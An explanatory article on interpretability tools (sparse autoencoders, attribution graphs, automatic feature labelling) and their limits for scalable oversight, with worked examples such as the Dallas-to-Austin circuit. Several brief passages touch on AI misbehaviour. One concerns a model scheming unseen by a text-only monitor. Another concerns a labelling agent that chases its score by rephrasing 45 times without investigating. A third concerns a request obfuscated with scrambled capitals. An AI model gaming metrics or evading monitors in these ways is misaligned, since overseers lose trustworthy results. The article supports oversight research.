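# Reading Sparse Autoencoders and Attribution Graphs Without Experts, and What It Means for Scalable Oversight

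## What the tools produce and what it means to read them

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour from the computations inside it. This is difficult because training, not a programmer, sets the billions of numbers in a language model, and none of them is labelled with its purpose. Sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs are two of the field's main tools. A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's internal state into parts that a person may be able to name. An attribution graph links such parts into a diagram of how the model reached one output. Neither tool names the parts, and the researchers who build the tools have done much of the naming.

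How useful the tools are for supervising AI depends heavily on whether anyone other than an expert, including a machine, can read their output. A safety team could read a few dozen diagrams by hand, but not one for every answer that a widely used model gives.

### Neurons and sparse autoencoders

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. At each point in the stack, the model holds a list of numbers for the token, called an activation. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then transforms the result for each token separately. Both add their output to a running total called the residual stream, which later layers read. After the last layer, the model converts this total into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and these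 scores determine the probability that each token comes next.

Each neuron in an MLP produces one number per token. Reading a model one neuron at a time, by looking at the text that makes each one fire, often fails because a single neuron can respond to unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by storing each concept as a direction, a particular mix of many neurons. These directions overlap, but the overlaps cause little interference because few concepts are present at once.

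Superposition may not be the only reason a neuron responds to unrelated contexts. Bricken and colleagues give an example with a single on-off neuron and four equally common contexts, each of which calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires in only one context, the model can predict the token exactly there but has to split its prediction among three tokens in the other contexts, for an average loss of ¾ × ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron fires in two contexts, the model always splits its prediction between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training lowers the loss, so it favours the neuron that fires in two unrelated contexts.

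A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, much simpler network that researchers train on the activations of the first. In the version of Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, an encoder turns an activation $x$ into a strength for each of many features:

$$f_i(x) = \text{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a feature whose input falls short stays off. A decoder then rebuilds the activation by adding up the features' directions $d_i$, each multiplied by its strength:

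$$\hat{x} = b^{dec} + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Training minimises the error of the rebuild plus a penalty on the total strength in use:

$$L = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \|d_i\|$$

To see what the penalty does, suppose a model has two neurons and three concepts: citations in the direction (1, 0), Korean text in the direction (0, 1) and web requests in the direction (0.6, 0.8). A web request of strength 5 gives the activation (3, 4). The first neuron's value is 3, as it would be for a citation of strength 3, so that value alone doesn't show which of them is present. An autoencoder with all three directions in its dictionary could describe (3, 4) as citation 3 plus Korean 4. This reconstructs the activation exactly, so with λ = 0.1 the loss is just the penalty, 0.1 × 7 = 0.70. Using the web-request feature alone at 4.8 reconstructs (2.88, 3.84), with a squared error of 0.04,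 and gives a lower loss of 0.04 + 0.1 × 4.8 = 0.52. An encoder whose weights equal the three directions, with biases of −4, −4 and −0.2, produces this one-feature description: the sums are −1, 0 and 4.8, and after ReLU only the last is nonzero.

The loss penalizes long descriptions but doesn't measure meaning. Researchers hope that short descriptions line up with human concepts, and they often seem to, even at a scale far beyond the toy example. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's commercial model. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstruction captured at least 65 percent of the variation in the activations, leaving the rest out of the description.

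Later autoencoders differ in design. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) penalises the number of active features instead of their total strength, and gives each feature its own threshold below which it counts as off. Its dictionaries have from about 16,000 to a million entries and cover every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models. They are public, so outside researchers can use them without training their own.

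### Transcoders and the replacement model

An SAE describes a state but does not show how an MLP turned one state into the next, and much of the computation happens in MLPs. A transcoder has the same encoder and decoder structure as an SAE, but it learns to reproduce an MLP's output from the MLP's input. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) uses the loss $\|\text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x)\|^2$ plus a sparsity penalty on the features.

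Dunefsky and colleagues also checked whether the change of target makes features harder to read. They mixed 50 random transcoder features with 50 random SAE features from the same layer of a small model, and looked for a pattern in each feature's text without knowing which tool it came from. They found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE ones. So even the people who had built the tool found no clear pattern in roughly one feature in five.

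Most current attribution graphs are based on the method in *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), an Anthropic paper that uses a cross-layer transcoder. Each of the transcoder's features reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones, which shortens the chains a reader has to follow. Substituting the transcoder for the model's MLPs gives a replacement model, built from features instead of neurons. The best replacement model for an 18-layer research model picked the same next token as the original half the time, on varied prompts that the original completed correctly but without great confidence.

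Matching the original half the time is not enough to explain it. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a *local* replacement model for each prompt. They run the original on the prompt, record the transcoder's error at every layer and token, and add those errors back as constants. They also freeze the attention patterns (how much each token draws on each earlier one) and the scaling factors that keep the numbers in range. The outputs then match exactly on that prompt, but this does not show that the two models produce them in the same way, and the constants would be wrong for a different prompt.

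### Building an attribution graph

What the freezing buys is simple arithmetic. Between one feature and the next only additions and multiplications by fixed numbers remain, so one can say exactly how much each feature contributed to each later one. The graph has four kinds of node: the tokens of the prompt, the active features at each token, the candidate output tokens, and error nodes, which stand for the constants added back. An arrow from a source $s$ to a target $t$ carries the weight

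$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of the source and $w_{s \to t}$ the strength of the connection. In the simplest case, with both features on the same token, the connection is the match between the direction in which the source writes and the direction from which the target reads (the dot product of the two vectors). A feature active at 4, with a connection of 0.5 to a later feature, contributes 2. The contributions arriving at a feature add up to its input, before the threshold that decides whether it switches on.

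Error nodes have outgoing arrows but no incoming ones, so nothing can be traced back past them. Ameisen and colleagues describe a severe example, in which the model refused a request for password-stealing software disguised by scrambled capitals and letters. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so they could not trace the origin of the refusal. The graphs also treat attention patterns as fixed and do not explain them. When asked in which year World War II ended, with three years as options, the model answers "B", and the graph traces this answer to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)". The model recognises 1945 as correct through its attention patterns, so the graph does not show how it does so.

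Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so the software prunes the graph. It first rescales the weights of the arrows into each node so that they sum to one, giving a matrix $A$. Then it adds up the strength of paths of every length, as $A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$, and keeps the most influential nodes, adding them until they account for a chosen share of the total influence on the output. For one prompt that calls for an acronym, Ameisen and colleagues report these sizes. Completeness measures how much of the input to the important nodes the remaining graph accounts for.

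| Share of influence kept | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

No row in this table is the right one. The default is a compromise between keeping more of the graph and what people have the patience to read, and Ameisen and colleagues call their choice of thresholds arbitrary. Pruning leaves far more in the graphs for other prompts. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) works with heavily pruned graphs of 40 to 80 features and denser ones of about 585. According to *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), most graphs still have too many nodes to interpret by hand.

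### What a reader sees

The tools display a feature as an identifying number with evidence about what it represents. The main evidence is the text on which the feature fires most strongly, with the responsible tokens highlighted. For feature 31164353 in the largest dictionary of Templeton and colleagues, every top example mentions the Golden Gate Bridge. Weaker activations can show that a feature is broader than its top examples suggest. This one also responds faintly to other bridges and to nearby tourist attractions, so the label "Golden Gate Bridge" describes its strongest activations better than its full range. The display also lists the output tokens that the feature directly promotes and suppresses, which helps most for features in late layers.

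An attribution graph adds arrows between features, but the reader has to put into words what it shows. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) provides an open library for finding and testing such graphs. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* describes a public interface on the website Neuronpedia, where anyone with a browser can generate a graph for a prompt of their choice, annotate it and share it, so making a graph no longer requires a specialist.

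Some researchers build the graph directly from neurons, as *ADAG* (2026) does, and *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) calls many transcoder features neurons in disguise. The display and the work of reading it stay much the same when the graph uses neurons instead of features.

### The four reading tasks

Reading the tools' output involves four tasks: labelling a part; grouping parts; proposing what the computation does; and checking the proposal and judging what it means for safety. An example from Ameisen and colleagues shows all four. Given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the 18-layer model completes the acronym with "DAG".

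Labelling means writing a short description of one feature. Features close to the input ("the word *digital*") or the output ("promotes *DAG*") are fairly easy to label, while those in the middle layers are more abstract and harder. Mistakes are common even in easy cases. When Ameisen and colleagues studied two-digit addition, where they could plot a feature's response to every possible sum, they found that they had mislabelled numerous features from text examples alone. They had thought one feature detected sums ending in 5, but it actually detects a number ending in 6 added to a number ending in 9. No such plot exists for a feature about refusals, so similar errors there would go unnoticed.

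Three features in the acronym graph respond to "digital" in different cases and contexts. The reader merges them into one supernode because all that matters for this prompt is that the word starts with D. Grouping depends on the question, so a different prompt could call for keeping the three separate. Ameisen and colleagues tried clustering algorithms but found none that covered the groupings they needed, so they grouped features by hand. They describe this process as somewhat subjective and leave readers to decide whether the groups are sensible. Readers can check a label against the feature's text, but it is less clear what they could check a grouping against.

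The next step is to propose a mechanism. In this example, the proposed mechanism has three parallel paths, which start from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each path runs through features that promote the right letter in the right position, and all three meet in features that promote "DAG". The word "National" hardly appears in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suppose that it acts through attention, an inference that requires knowing what the method leaves out. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which applies the method to a model that also takes images, relies on human experts to derive the final circuit from the graph.

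Researchers check a proposal by steering, which means raising, lowering or removing a feature inside the original model and seeing whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts. In the acronym example, suppressing the "Digital" group weakens the features for the letter D, as predicted. Across 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first feature. This is decent support for the graphs in general, but single steering results are easy to over-read. With attention frozen, the direct effect of one linked feature on the next is nearly bound to appear, so only the effects further along test the graph. Ameisen and colleagues also often had to push features to negative values to change the output, and they usually reported the range of layers where the effect was largest.

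*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) offers a stricter version. Qwen-3 models were given prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where choosing "an" over "a" depends on anticipating the word "accountant". Switching off the features for the planned word made correct uses of "an" less likely. In cases where a model had failed, multiplying those features by five made "an" much more likely, while multiplying randomly chosen features did not help. Knowing that a steering result needs this kind of comparison is part of the expertise required to read it.

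The last task also requires someone to judge whether a confirmed mechanism is dangerous in the setting where the model will run, which no steering experiment can establish. Templeton and colleagues found features for deception, power-seeking and flaws in computer code, but warned against reading much into their existence, since a model can represent lying without lying itself. Even a correctly labelled deception feature may fire because the model is summarising a spy novel.

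### Three meanings of "without experts"

A reading can do without expert interpretation in three ways, and success at one says little about the others.

The whole process may run without a human. A language model labels the features, groups them and writes the account, and another program acts on it, for instance by holding back a model's release. Using language models to write, and usually to score, descriptions of a model's parts is called automated interpretability. Since no person would catch a mistake, the scoring has to, and it would fail to do so if plausible descriptions scored higher than true ones.

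Laypeople, such as officials or product managers, could read machine-written labels and decide how to act on them. They can tell whether the explanation is coherent, but it is harder for them to tell whether it is true, because the likely faults (a path that ended in an error node, a feature with two unrelated meanings) tend to disappear from a plain-English summary of the graph.

An expert may instead spot-check a random sample of labels. This works well for estimating an average, since 5 wrong labels in a random 100 suggest an error rate of around 5 percent, but it is likely to miss rare and important cases. If 10 features out of 100,000 matter for safety, a random sample of 100 has about a 1 percent chance of including any of them, so the expert needs another way to decide where to look.

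The boundaries are not sharp, because experts can also write their judgment into a rule. Hanna and Ameisen replaced their manual search for planning features with a program. It selects features that are active at the end of the prompt and either promote the planned word or have that word in five of the ten texts that activate them most. The program found much the same features as the manual search. Experts no longer read each feature, but two experts had to decide what to look for and know what a good result looked like.

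These tools are relevant to scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems in ways that keep working as the systems outgrow what people can check directly. This can happen because there are more outputs than reviewers, because an agent acts before anyone has read its plan, or because the reviewer cannot tell a good answer from a bad one. Looking inside a model is attractive in all these cases because the output may leave out what matters. Hanna and Ameisen note that a model able to plan without writing the plan down could scheme without alerting a monitor that has access only to its text.

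However, dictionaries of that size have too many features to read by hand. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) consider it infeasible in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, and a rough calculation supports this. About 65 percent of the features in Templeton and colleagues' largest dictionary never fired in a sample of ten million tokens. At one minute each, labelling the other 12 million would take one person about a hundred working years, for a single layer of a single model, and labelling is only the first of the four tasks. The questions are which of the tasks machines or untrained people can do, under which of the three arrangements, and what evidence other than an expert's agreement would show that the resulting reading is correct.

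## A graph read by hand: the capital of the state containing Dallas

Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Austin". Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used an attribution graph to find out how. Haiku, Anthropic's small commercial model at the time, could have worked in two steps, recalling first that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin. It could also have memorised the answer from a similar sentence in its training data, and the output would be the same. Reading this graph is about as easy as graph reading gets, because the reader knows the geography and has only two explanations to choose between, but it still takes judgement at every step.

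### Deciding what to leave out

The transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, and around 235 of them are active on an average token. Pruning removes most of the resulting nodes, but according to Ameisen and colleagues a pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows, so the reader makes a further selection by hand. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) reports a graph of 1,182 features for the same prompt in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, at the paper's chosen threshold. A public hand-annotated version keeps 22 features, most of them in five named groups.

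Much of what the reader drops is necessary but doesn't explain the model's specific answer. In an arithmetic problem, many features only detect that the text is about numbers, and others favour any number as the answer. Because hand-drawn diagrams leave out such features on purpose, Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure how much of the model's behaviour the diagrams account for. Birardi and Paulo did measure this for the annotated Gemma graph, and found that only 30 percent of the influence running from the prompt to the answer passes through the chosen features. That may be fine if the other 70 percent passes through equally generic features, but the diagram doesn't show whether it does.

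It takes experience to know which nodes are safe to ignore, because even nodes that look unimportant, such as those on punctuation, can matter. When Haiku wrote the second line of a rhyming couplet, Lindsey and colleagues found features for the possible rhymes "rabbit" and "habit" on the line break, before the line had begun. They had expected the model to improvise the rhyme at the end of the line, and a reader who skipped the line break would have kept that wrong expectation.

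### Labels and groups

To label the remaining features, the reader has to tell input features from output features. Input features fire on a word such as "Dallas", while output features fire just before the model produces a word and get labels like "say Austin". One prompt is often not enough to distinguish them. Birardi and Paulo describe a Gemma feature that peaks on "is" in the Dallas prompt, so it looks like a detector for the verb. On other prompts it also fires on "the" and "as", and most strongly on a "the" directly before "capital". They conclude that it promotes the word "capital".

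The direction of a feature's effect matters too. One late feature in the Haiku graph fires where "Austin" is the likely next word, but it makes that word *less* likely. A reader who went by the text examples alone would mistake it for a "say Austin" feature. Lindsey and colleagues often see features like this one and suspect that they regulate the model's confidence, though they aren't sure.

The groups in the Haiku graph include "Dallas", "Texas", "capital", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Ameisen and colleagues generally want the members of a group to promote one another and to push later nodes in the same direction, but this doesn't determine how broad a group should be. One of the Texas features responds to text about law and government in Texas. Only the Texas part matters for this prompt, so the feature goes in the "Texas" group.

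A group can also be too broad. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, which uses a language model to do the grouping, includes a rule that human readers probably apply without stating it. Under this rule, the surrounding Southern states might form one group for the Dallas prompt, but Texas should stay separate. If Texas were grouped with its neighbours, the middle step of the explanation would be "some Southern state", which could not explain why the answer is Austin.

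With the groups in place, the reader can follow the arrows. "Dallas" promotes "Texas", "capital" promotes "say a capital", and "Texas" and "say a capital" together promote "say Austin". These arrows form the two-step route, but others run directly from Dallas features to Austin features, bypassing Texas. The model appears to reason in two steps and use a shortcut at the same time. Lindsey and colleagues found parallel routes like these on almost every prompt they studied, so a reader who stops at the first path that makes sense will usually miss others.

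### Suppressing and swapping groups

All of this describes the replacement model. To test whether Haiku itself works this way, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed one group of features at a time in the original model, setting those features to a negative multiple of their normal values. They had fixed the labels and groups beforehand, so they could not adjust them to fit the results.

Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but left "say a capital" largely unchanged. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left "Texas" largely unchanged. The answers changed too. Suppressing "Dallas" made the model name other state capitals, and suppressing "say a capital" made it continue with words that were not capitals.

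These results fit the graph, but suppression is a fairly weak test, since almost any large disturbance can make a model less sure of its answer. In three of the four kinds of question Birardi and Paulo tried, random sets of features suppressed the original answer more than the labelled features did, without steering the model towards any particular new answer.

A swap test is harder to pass by accident, because the model has to produce one specific word. Lindsey and colleagues made a second graph for the same sentence with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas", and found California features where the first graph had Texas ones. When they suppressed the Texas features on the original Dallas prompt and switched on the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". The prompt still mentioned Dallas, so a memorised link from Dallas to Austin cannot explain the new answer. Some swaps with places that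 are not US states needed a stronger intervention, perhaps because their features fit less naturally into this circuit.

Hanna and colleagues repeated the swap in Gemma 2 2B, where "Austin" started with a probability of 44 percent. They multiplied the Texas features by −4 and set the California features to ten times their original value. "Sacramento" became the top answer at 30 percent, and "Austin" fell to 9 percent. They applied the change only in layers 16 to 21, which are late enough for all the chosen features to have an effect. The graph does not include these settings, so the reader has to find them, and someone who picked poor ones could wrongly conclude that the explanation had failed.

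Birardi and Paulo extended the test to the other 49 states. For each one, they suppressed that state's features, which a program had selected, switched on features from the hand-annotated Dallas graph, and checked whether the model now answered "Austin".

| Features switched on | States where the answer became "Austin" |
|---|---|
| Hand-annotated groups | 38 of 49 |
| Same features, group names shuffled | 0 of 49 |
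| 100 most influential features, ungrouped | 6 of 49 |

The scoring is generous, since a state counted as a success if any of several combinations of groups worked at any of several strengths. But the shuffled version was scored the same way and never succeeded. So the human grouping did capture something real about the model, and swaps can test a grouping without relying on whether it looks sensible. An automatic grouping did about as well, with 40 successes out of 49. However, Dallas was the only graph in the data with a public human annotation, so the result is little evidence of how good human groupings usually are.

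### How long a reading takes and how often it works

*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* estimates that fully annotating a graph takes one to two researcher-hours. Birardi and Paulo give a figure of about two hours per prompt for an experienced reader. These estimates are not fully independent, because both trace back to people who developed the method. The first goes back to Lindsey and colleagues, who write that a trained reader can spot key mechanisms in under ten minutes and that the overall picture is usually clear within one to two hours. The second comes from a 2025 video panel that included Jack Lindsey and Emmanuel Ameisen, who were the lead authors on the two Anthropic papers. Both are impressions, and no one seems to have timed a sample of readers.

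The one-to-two-hour figure excludes some of the testing and the time needed to learn the interface, which Lindsey and colleagues call fairly complex. They note that validation can take more time, and the California swap required reading a second graph.

The estimate of one to two hours per graph is also for graphs that work. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they caution that this is hard to quantify. If a failed graph took as long as a successful one, each useful reading would take four to eight hours. The real time is probably lower, because a skilled reader can give up early on a hopeless graph, but a novice may not recognise one. The published examples, including Dallas, all come from the successful quarter. Even in these, Lindsey and colleagues believe they captured only a small fraction of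 the mechanisms involved.

### Knowing when a missing part matters

In the Gemma version of the Dallas graph, the swapped Texas features are on the token "Dallas", but the answer comes after "is", so an attention step has to carry the information from one token to the other. The graph shows that the information arrived but does not explain why the model moved it. This gap doesn't matter much when the question is whether the model uses Texas as an intermediate step.

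In other cases, such as the multiple-choice question about World War II, the missing part is the whole explanation, and a reader who does not know how attention works could easily mistake the graph for a complete account. Neuronpedia, the website that hosts the public graph browser, has since added support for graphs with attention nodes for one small model, Qwen3-1.7B, using a method from the research group OpenMOSS. Its demonstration uses the Dallas prompt again. The new nodes fill part of the gap, but they come with their own displays, which the reader also has to interpret.

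Features that stay off are harder to notice. Haiku has "can't answer" features that are on by default, and features for familiar names switch them off. To explain why the model confidently makes something up, a reader has to ask what turned the "can't answer" features off, but the graph shows only active features. Ameisen and colleagues found these features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin". A reader would have to suspect that something was missing before thinking of that comparison.

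Error nodes are at least visible in the graph, but they are common. The largest transcoder for Haiku had a reconstruction error of about 22 percent, compared with 11.5 percent for the smaller 18-layer research model. Researchers from five organisations published a joint review of circuit tracing in August 2025. In its section on replications, Michael Hanna, Owen Lewis and Emmanuel Ameisen report that in many cases there are too many error nodes for researchers to trace the important circuits.

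The same review compares a graph to an execution trace, a record of one run of a program. A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but it doesn't directly show how the model adds numbers in general. Labels can hide this limit. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them, but found none. A label such as "say 'during'" therefore suggests a more general feature than the model may have, and the same could be true of "say Austin".

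Given these gaps, a graph in which the reader finds nothing worrying is weak evidence that the model is safe. Lindsey and colleagues think that their method would very likely miss important safety-relevant computation, and that a failure to find problems should change one's estimate of the danger only modestly.

### Public tools and the supply of readers

Anthropic released the open library and the public graph browser in May 2025. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, two participants in its fellowship programme, wrote the library, and Decode Research connected it to Neuronpedia. Visitors to Neuronpedia can make a graph in seconds, change feature values and see machine-written feature labels. Hanna and colleagues wanted circuit tracing to be accessible to people whatever their technical experience or computing resources.

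Neuronpedia counted almost 5,000 user-generated graphs soon after the release, and the joint review gives a total of over 7,000 by August. These numbers don't show how many graphs anyone read carefully, let alone correctly. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) used 15 reference graphs from the circuit-tracer project itself for its comparison with human annotations. More annotated graphs may exist, since a user's annotations are stored in the graph's web address and can be shared privately. But the public record contains far more graphs than readings, and Hanna and colleagues still describe labelling and grouping as "highly manual".

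It is unknown whether wider access has produced more competent readers. No published study appears to have tested untrained people on these graphs, or to have given several experts the same graph to see whether they group its features the same way and reach the same explanation. The comparison with 15 human-annotated graphs scores machine groupings against existing human ones, so it does not test untrained readers or measure how much human readers differ. A study could adapt the swap experiments by giving each reader an unlabelled graph, asking which features to exchange to get a particular new answer, and running the exchange. This would measure skill without relying on an expert's opinion of the reading. The joint review raises, as an open question, the related idea of timing how long researchers take to explain a new behaviour correctly.

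## Automatic labels for single features, compared with experts

Researchers have automated labelling further than any other reading task. A language model can write a label in seconds and a second call can score it, so a whole dictionary can have labels that no person has read. It is harder to tell whether these labels match an expert's, because the easiest way to compare them is with the same automatic score.

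### The explainer and the simulator

The method began with neurons. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 passages on which a neuron fired, along with the neuron's activation at each token, and had it write a short explanation. GPT-4 then simulated the neuron, using only the explanation and some text to guess how strongly it would fire on each token. The explanation's score is the correlation between these guesses and the true activations. It is 1 if they rise and fall together, and near 0 if the explanation doesn't help.

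OpenAI published GPT-4's explanations for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. Over 1,000 of them scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly, and human-written explanations were better. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) found problems even among the 0.6 percent of neurons that GPT-4 rated as well explained. These neurons fired in only 64 percent of the cases where their explanations implied they would, and the explanations covered only half of the actual firings. Interventions on the neurons gave no evidence that they had the effects their explanations suggested.

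### Delphi, detection and fuzzing

Paulo and colleagues adapted the approach to sparse autoencoders and released it as an open library called Delphi, now a common way to label features. Delphi records where each feature fires in a large body of text. It then gives a language model 40 snippets of 32 tokens each, with the firing tokens marked, and prompts the model for a short description of the pattern.

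The choice of examples affects the label. For one feature, the strongest examples led to a label about buffers that separate or protect things. Examples from the feature's full range added "buff" and the television character Buffy to the label, and raised its accuracy on one test from 74 to 93 percent. For another feature, the full range produced a vague label about prepositions and articles, while the strongest examples showed that the feature was about food, often leftovers.

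Delphi replaces the simulator with simpler yes-or-no tests. In detection, a scorer model uses the label to predict which snippets make the feature fire. In fuzzing, each snippet has some tokens marked, and the scorer predicts whether the feature fires on them. Randomly assigned labels score about 51 percent on both tests, and typical Delphi labels score around 75 percent.

The two tests can give different results for the same label. One label, which described verbs that link a subject to additional information, scored 90 percent on fuzzing because it helped the scorer recognise a marked "is" as correct. It scored only 43 percent on detection because it gave too little information to identify which sentences activate the feature.

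With Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, writing labels would cost about $20 per 100,000 features. Scoring the same number of labels costs far more, at $588 for detection and $676 for fuzzing. Labeling a feature and running both tests costs about 1.3 cents in total. Simulation costs at least five times as much as either test.

### Scoring a label by hand

A 2024 post by EleutherAI, the research group behind Delphi, gives the example of a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word *stop*" is too broad, and "*stop* after *don't*" is too narrow. Here is a detection test of both labels on eight invented sentences.

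| Sentence | Does the feature fire? | Prediction from "the word *stop*" | Prediction from "*stop* after *don't*" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Please don't stop the music | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| They don't stop for lunch | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The rain won't stop tonight | Yes | Yes | No |
| He won't stop humming | Yes | Yes | No |
| The bus stop has moved | No | Yes | No |
| Stop at the red light | No | Yes | No |
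| She sold three pears | No | No | No |
| Prices rose in March | No | No | No |
| **Correct predictions** | | **6 of 8** | **6 of 8** |

Both labels score 75 percent but make opposite errors. The broad label matches six sentences, including all four that make the feature fire, so it has full recall but a precision of two thirds. The narrow label matches only two of those four sentences and no others, so it has full precision but a recall of one half.

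This test is stricter than the usual one because it includes two sentences chosen to show that the broad label is too broad. Delphi normally draws its non-firing snippets at random, and few random snippets contain the word "stop". If two more sentences like the one about pears replaced the bus stop and the red light, the broad label would score 8 out of 8, the same as a fully correct label. The narrow label would still score 6. Fuzzing would also miss the broad label's error if all the snippets came from sentences where the feature fires, as in EleutherAI's 2024 version. Some snippets would have "stop" marked and others a word like "music", so the scorer could tell them apart using the broad label alone.

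### Nineteen failures in fifty labels

Parkhamchuk and Payne, who worked together in a mentoring programme for AI safety research in autumn 2025, read and judged Delphi's labels for the first 50 features of a public autoencoder. The autoencoder has about 16,000 features and was trained on layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B. A label had to account for most of the feature's activations, be short, fit edge cases and weak activations, have clear boundaries, and mention any clear effect on the model's output. Nineteen of the 50 labels failed at least one of these criteria.

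| Type of failure | Labels | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Too broad or too narrow | 7 | A list of tokens that missed a pattern involving paragraph breaks |
| Missed that the feature is about output | 7 | A description of input text for a feature that anticipates words about applications |
| Factually wrong | 2 | "Short substrings" for a feature that fires on tokens ending in "u" |
| Unclear or too long | 3 | 89 words for a pattern that takes 14 to describe |

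The failure rate of 38 percent depends on what one expects a label to do. Only two labels were plainly false. The seven output failures were almost inevitable, because Delphi doesn't check which tokens a feature promotes. If they didn't count as failures, the rate would be 24 percent. Parkhamchuk and Payne also did the judging themselves, and another pair of readers might have judged some labels differently.

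They then built an agent, a language model that can use tools, to fix these problems. It could look at weak as well as strong activations, write sentences to test its hypothesis, steer the model, and score a draft label before revising it. One feature seemed to be about videos, but it did not activate on sentences the agent wrote about music videos, so the agent concluded that the feature responds to recorded evidence.

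The agent cost between $0.39 and $1.70 per feature. At that price, labelling the about 12 million active features in Templeton and colleagues' largest dictionary would cost roughly $5 million to $20 million. Delphi's published costs imply about $150,000 for the same job, including scoring.

### Why the experts scored lower

Parkhamchuk and Payne also had interpretability researchers label 27 of the features, using prompt tests and steering on Neuronpedia. A third test, the embedding score, used a small model to measure whether a label's text was more similar to snippets where the feature fired than to snippets where it didn't.

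| Label written by | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average | Features won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% | 13 |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% | 13 |
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% | 1 |

The experts wrote their labels to meet the five criteria, so the labels covered weak activations and effects on output. More than 98 percent of activations are weak, and these are much noisier than the top examples, so a label that allows for them needs qualifications. Parkhamchuk and Payne think the scorer makes mistakes when applying these qualifications.

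One feature makes this explanation convincing. Delphi's label, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5 percent on detection. The expert's label scored 59 percent. It described the feature as firing on "so" or "thus" in "so far" and "thus far", and on "to" in "to date". Every sentence containing "so far" fits both labels, so a scorer that applied them literally would give the same answer with either one. The expert's label could score lower only on sentences with "thus far" or "to date" where the feature did not fire, and these should be rare in a random sample. Most of the gap therefore probably comes from the scorer misapplying the longer label.

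The embedding scores also support this. On that test, which doesn't require a model to apply the label as a rule, the expert labels scored less than two points below the automatic ones.

Labels about output have a different problem. To use one for detection, the scorer has to work out where Gemma would predict a certain kind of word, which is much harder than spotting a pattern in the text. For the feature that predicts words about applications, the expert's label described this effect and scored 55 percent on detection, while Delphi's label described the text where the feature fires and scored 85.5 percent.

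### Do machines label as well as experts?

These results could mean that machines now label features at least as well as experts do. Paulo and colleagues found some support for this when they scored human labels for 100 features. The human labels had a median of 75 percent on fuzzing and 74 percent on detection, against 76 and 74 percent for labels by Llama 3.1 70B. The human labels did somewhat better on simulation, at 0.36 against 0.29.

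However, this result also shows that human labels don't have to score 58 percent. The difference is probably due to style. In a smaller test that EleutherAI reported in 2024, the human labeller was Gonçalo Paulo, who helped develop the scores and presumably knew what kind of label suits them. Even then, EleutherAI warned that people don't always write labels to score highly, and that labels people find good might need a different measure.

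The other possible explanation is that the score measures the wrong thing, and the agent's behaviour supports this. In one run, the agent rephrased its label 45 times in pursuit of a 2 percent gain, without investigating the feature further. It rarely used the steering tool, because learning about a feature's effects did not raise the score. As Parkhamchuk and Payne improved its instructions, its labels became more like Delphi's. Both Delphi and the agent scored lower than a simple script that tried several styles of label and kept the highest-scoring one.

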